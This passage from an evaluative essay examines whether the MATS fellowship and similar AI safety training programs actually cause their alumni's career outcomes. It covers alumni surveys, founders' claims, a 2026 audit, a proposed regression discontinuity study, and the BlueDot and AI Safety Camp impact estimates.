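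Of the alumni who responded, 8% said MATS had not contributed to their progress through job applications, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had provided "legible career capital", meaning credentials that employers recognise. These percentages are consistent with being out of the 39 people who got past a first interview, which would make them three, 19 and 15 people. But MATS could have helped with applications that would have succeeded anyway, and it did not report how many alumni thought they would have missed out on the job without it.

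Alumni gave similar reasons in the 2025 survey. They cited increased skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. MATS concluded that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but increased skill was the most common reason on its list.

The founders made some of the strongest statements. One response to the 2024 survey, which Kidd attributes to Marius Hobbhahn, was that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A more cautious answer about Timaeus, which Kidd attributes to Jesse Hoogland, began "Very hard to say" and included a guess that a similar research agenda would probably have appeared, but more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought probably no version of it would have existed, and the founder of PRISM Eval said "possibly".

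Founders know their own histories well, so these answers deserve more weight than a checkbox answer about a LessWrong post. They still don't show how much of an organisation's impact is due to MATS. AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into research teams, also lists two founders of Apollo among its alumni. If Apollo needed both programs, each can truthfully claim that Apollo would not exist without it, but adding their claims together would count Apollo twice.

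### Harms that alumni reported

Besides the complaints about lost time and not belonging, one person said that leaving for the program had slightly damaged their relationship with their PhD supervisor. Another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Someone else wished they had attended a year later, with better machine learning skills, and worried that having already attended would count against them.

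One respondent probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. This person would be a success in a simple count of people who entered the field because of MATS.

MATS doesn't say how many alumni reported a harm. Its question was also a poor way to find people whom the program had discouraged from doing research altogether, because it asked about outcomes that respondents had already listed, such as publications and job offers. Those people would have had few outcomes to list and less reason to answer the survey.

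### The 2026 audit

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programs that train people for the field, using AI to find their published claims and checking each figure by hand. None of the 17 had published a comparison group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for their surveys, two published caveats next to their main figures, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

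MATS was among the most transparent of the 17. Thomas-Walters still thought its results might mostly reflect whom it selects, and pointed to the 30% of alumni who would have taken part without a stipend. People keen enough to work unpaid are also the most likely to have gone into alignment research without MATS.

That may well be true of some of them, but the stipend answer is weak evidence for it. Someone with no other way to reach a good mentor would also have a strong reason to come unpaid, and MATS might make a large difference for that person. The answer also depends on savings, and a scholar who can afford a summer without income isn't necessarily more committed than one who can't. And alumni answered after the program, when they knew how much they had got out of it.

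MATS could test Thomas-Walters's argument with data it already has. The argument would gain support if the people who would have come unpaid were less likely to say that their publication depended on MATS. If they were more likely to say so, their willingness to come unpaid probably reflected the value of the program.

But the worry about selection doesn't depend on the stipend answer. Kidd has said that many applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. The people it accepts are presumably stronger still, and many of them would probably do well even without the program.

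Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it is fine if some of them would have been hired anyway. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them whatever they need to succeed. Kidd argued that they would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option. In an earlier discussion, Kidd had said that their realistic alternative was to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor replied to their emails.

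Strong applicants who choose MATS presumably expect it to be their best option, but their choice doesn't show how much better it is than the next one. Getting someone into the field sooner also adds less than recruiting someone new, though the gap narrows if time is short. If a researcher would otherwise have entered the field six months later and worked in it for ten years, MATS adds half a year of research, or 5% of what it would add by recruiting someone who would never have entered. If only the next four years matter, the figure is 12.5%. Kidd expects human-level AI within a few years, so MATS's approach is more reasonable on his assumptions than on those of someone who expects it to take decades.

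Thomas-Walters answered that a focus on acceleration makes the program easier to evaluate. The date of a person's first job in AI safety is often public, so MATS could compare how long its alumni took to get such a job with how long similar applicants took without the program.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact, none of them public, and suggested that these might be better than an independent study. The funder employs many of the people who know the field well enough to judge research. A critic replied that choosing the best grant available is a different job from measuring what a program caused. Others wanted to see the evaluations. The fact that they exist is some reason to think MATS has faced harder questions than those in its survey, but outsiders don't know the answers.

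### Whether someone else would have got the job

Even if an alumnus owes their job to MATS, the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters argued that a job placement makes the field grow only if the person would not have got the job without the program and the employer would not have found an equally good candidate. None of the 17 programs had published anything on the second condition.

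Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of the 25 respondents who accepted job offers would not have got them without MATS, and that employers could have filled six of those ten jobs equally well. MATS would then have added four good hires to the field rather than 25. The gain could be higher, because a candidate who loses a job to a MATS alum might take another AI safety job that would have stayed empty. That depends on whether the field is short of people or jobs.

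Weronika Żurek's 2026 review of hiring in AI safety suggests that the answer depends on the role. Żurek found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who can build new programs, and estimated that research programs would produce between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026. If so, another junior researcher probably adds less now than when the surveyed alumni were looking for work. The same reasoning doesn't apply to founders, because they create jobs instead of competing for them.

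Several commenters on the audit pointed out that training programs also save employers time by finding and testing good candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a benefit and proposed asking hiring managers what the same search would have cost them. Hiring managers could also say, when they hire someone, who else reached the final stage and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

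### Comparing people just above and below the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity study, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so a difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program.

A hypothetical program scores its applicants out of 100, admits everyone with 70 or more, and checks 18 months later who is working full-time in AI safety.

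| Score | Admitted | Working in AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | no | 32% |
| 65–69 | no | 36% |
| 70–74 | yes | 52% |
| 75–79 | yes | 56% |

Stronger applicants generally do better, by four percentage points per band, so without the program one would expect 40% of the 70–74 band to be working in AI safety. In fact 52% are, so the program appears to add 12 points. Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected might give a gap of 40 points or more, mostly due to selection.

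Comparing only applicants near the cutoff can greatly shrink the gap between people who win research grants and people who don't. Across programs run by six funders in Europe and North America, 26% of people who won an early-career grant won a later one, compared with 15% of unsuccessful applicants. Among the 1,699 applicants closest to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, and even with that many people, the difference could have been chance.

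MATS has far fewer people to compare. With 20 applicants on each side of the cutoff, chance could easily move the difference by 30 points in either direction. Detecting a real 12-point effect reliably would take at least 270 people on each side. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's selection data, reports about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, roughly 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. Comparing everyone with an offer to everyone on the waiting list would still leave a margin of error of about 15 points. Thomas-Walters acknowledged the problem and suggested combining data from several programs. That would show whether such programs work on average, but it would be weaker evidence about MATS in particular.

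Thomas-Walters assumed that every program already has numerical application scores, but until summer 2026 each MATS mentor or research team reviewed its own applicants. A fair study of the early cohorts in the survey would therefore have to compare the applicants each mentor narrowly accepted with those the same mentor narrowly rejected, if MATS kept good enough records. Some rejected applicants will also have got into MATS later or joined a similar fellowship, which would shrink the measured effect even if such training makes a large difference.

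Some evidence suggests that applicants near the cutoff are hard to tell apart. MATS reports that information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. These figures cover only people who got in, so applications are probably better at separating strong applicants from weak ones across the whole pool.

A more serious limitation is that the method measures the effect only on borderline applicants. An organiser from ML4Good, another training program, expected that the best three participants in a group of 15 would often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the last applicant accepted with the first one rejected would show little about the program's effect on those three.

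Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to people near the cutoff. That's a reasonable guess, but Hobbhahn's statement about Apollo, if correct, is a counterexample. The best people may also be hard to identify when they apply. When a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". So some future founders may be near the cutoff, but they are so rare that a study of a few dozen people would probably include none.

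One commenter with a background in global health wanted MATS to go further and, for one round, pick fellows at random from its best applicants, which would deal with the selection problem directly. Kidd objected that each cohort matters when human-level AI may be only a few years away, and that slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Mentors volunteer, choose their own fellows and are, in Kidd's words, MATS's "main client". The most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

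These are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort, but much weaker reasons not to draw lots for the last few places among applicants whom a mentor considers equally good. Such a small lottery would need several rounds to produce a clear result. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, these reasons don't apply to a study of past applicants, because it would not change whom anyone works with. Kidd also gave arguments for randomising, including the possibility that MATS was choosing fellows badly and could quickly improve.

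The commenter who suggested randomising worried that a program could study its past applicants privately and publish the results only if they were good. Announcing the method and outcome measures in advance would help, as would having someone classify each person's career without knowing whether they had been in the program. Thomas-Walters added that programs would need applicants' consent, or another sound legal basis, to use their scores for research.

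### Two other attempts to measure impact

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, looked up the careers of 342 people it had accepted onto its 2022 alignment course. It judged that 18 were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by 2024. Because BlueDot searched for everyone online as well as sending a survey, its figures depend less on who chose to reply than MATS's 2024 figures do.

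The increase of 105 people cannot all be credited to the course, because the field was growing and many of them were already trying to enter it. BlueDot found that 85 of the 105 had wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and claimed only to have sped up or improved their careers. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. At £440 per student, the course cost about £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

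Kidd has said that most MATS applicants came through personal recommendations or had taken BlueDot's course, so MATS and BlueDot could both count the same researcher as a success.

AI Safety Camp commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb studied 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had published on AI after the camp but not before. It excluded people who already had relevant research experience, which left eight who might have changed careers because of the camp. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If none of the non-respondents felt the same way, the share would be four of 249, or 1.6%. Arb settled on a range of 5–10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

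Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the study had no comparison group. But Arb showed how its estimate changed under stricter assumptions, which MATS did not do in 2024. The 78% figure represents 38 people, including those who answered only "possibly". Treating MATS's non-respondents as Arb treated its own would make those 38 people 24% of everyone surveyed.

Thomas-Walters noted that AI Safety Camp had published the only outside assessment despite having much less money than most of the other programs. Kidd thought its lack of money was the reason, since better-funded programs had less need to persuade donors. His explanation is plausible, but it also means that the programs spending the most have had the least pressure to publish this kind of evidence. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, and said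 it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

MATS was working on an updated impact analysis at the time and wanted to hire an analyst to improve its data. In its job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026, updated 7 September), MATS called its understanding of its own impact "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst would track fellows' careers and research, and estimate how much difference an additional fellow or mentor makes. MATS said its standard was "counterfactual, marginal impact" and asked for someone who could recognise selection effects. The listed duties include collecting data on what happens to fellows, but not on what happens to the applicants MATS turned down.
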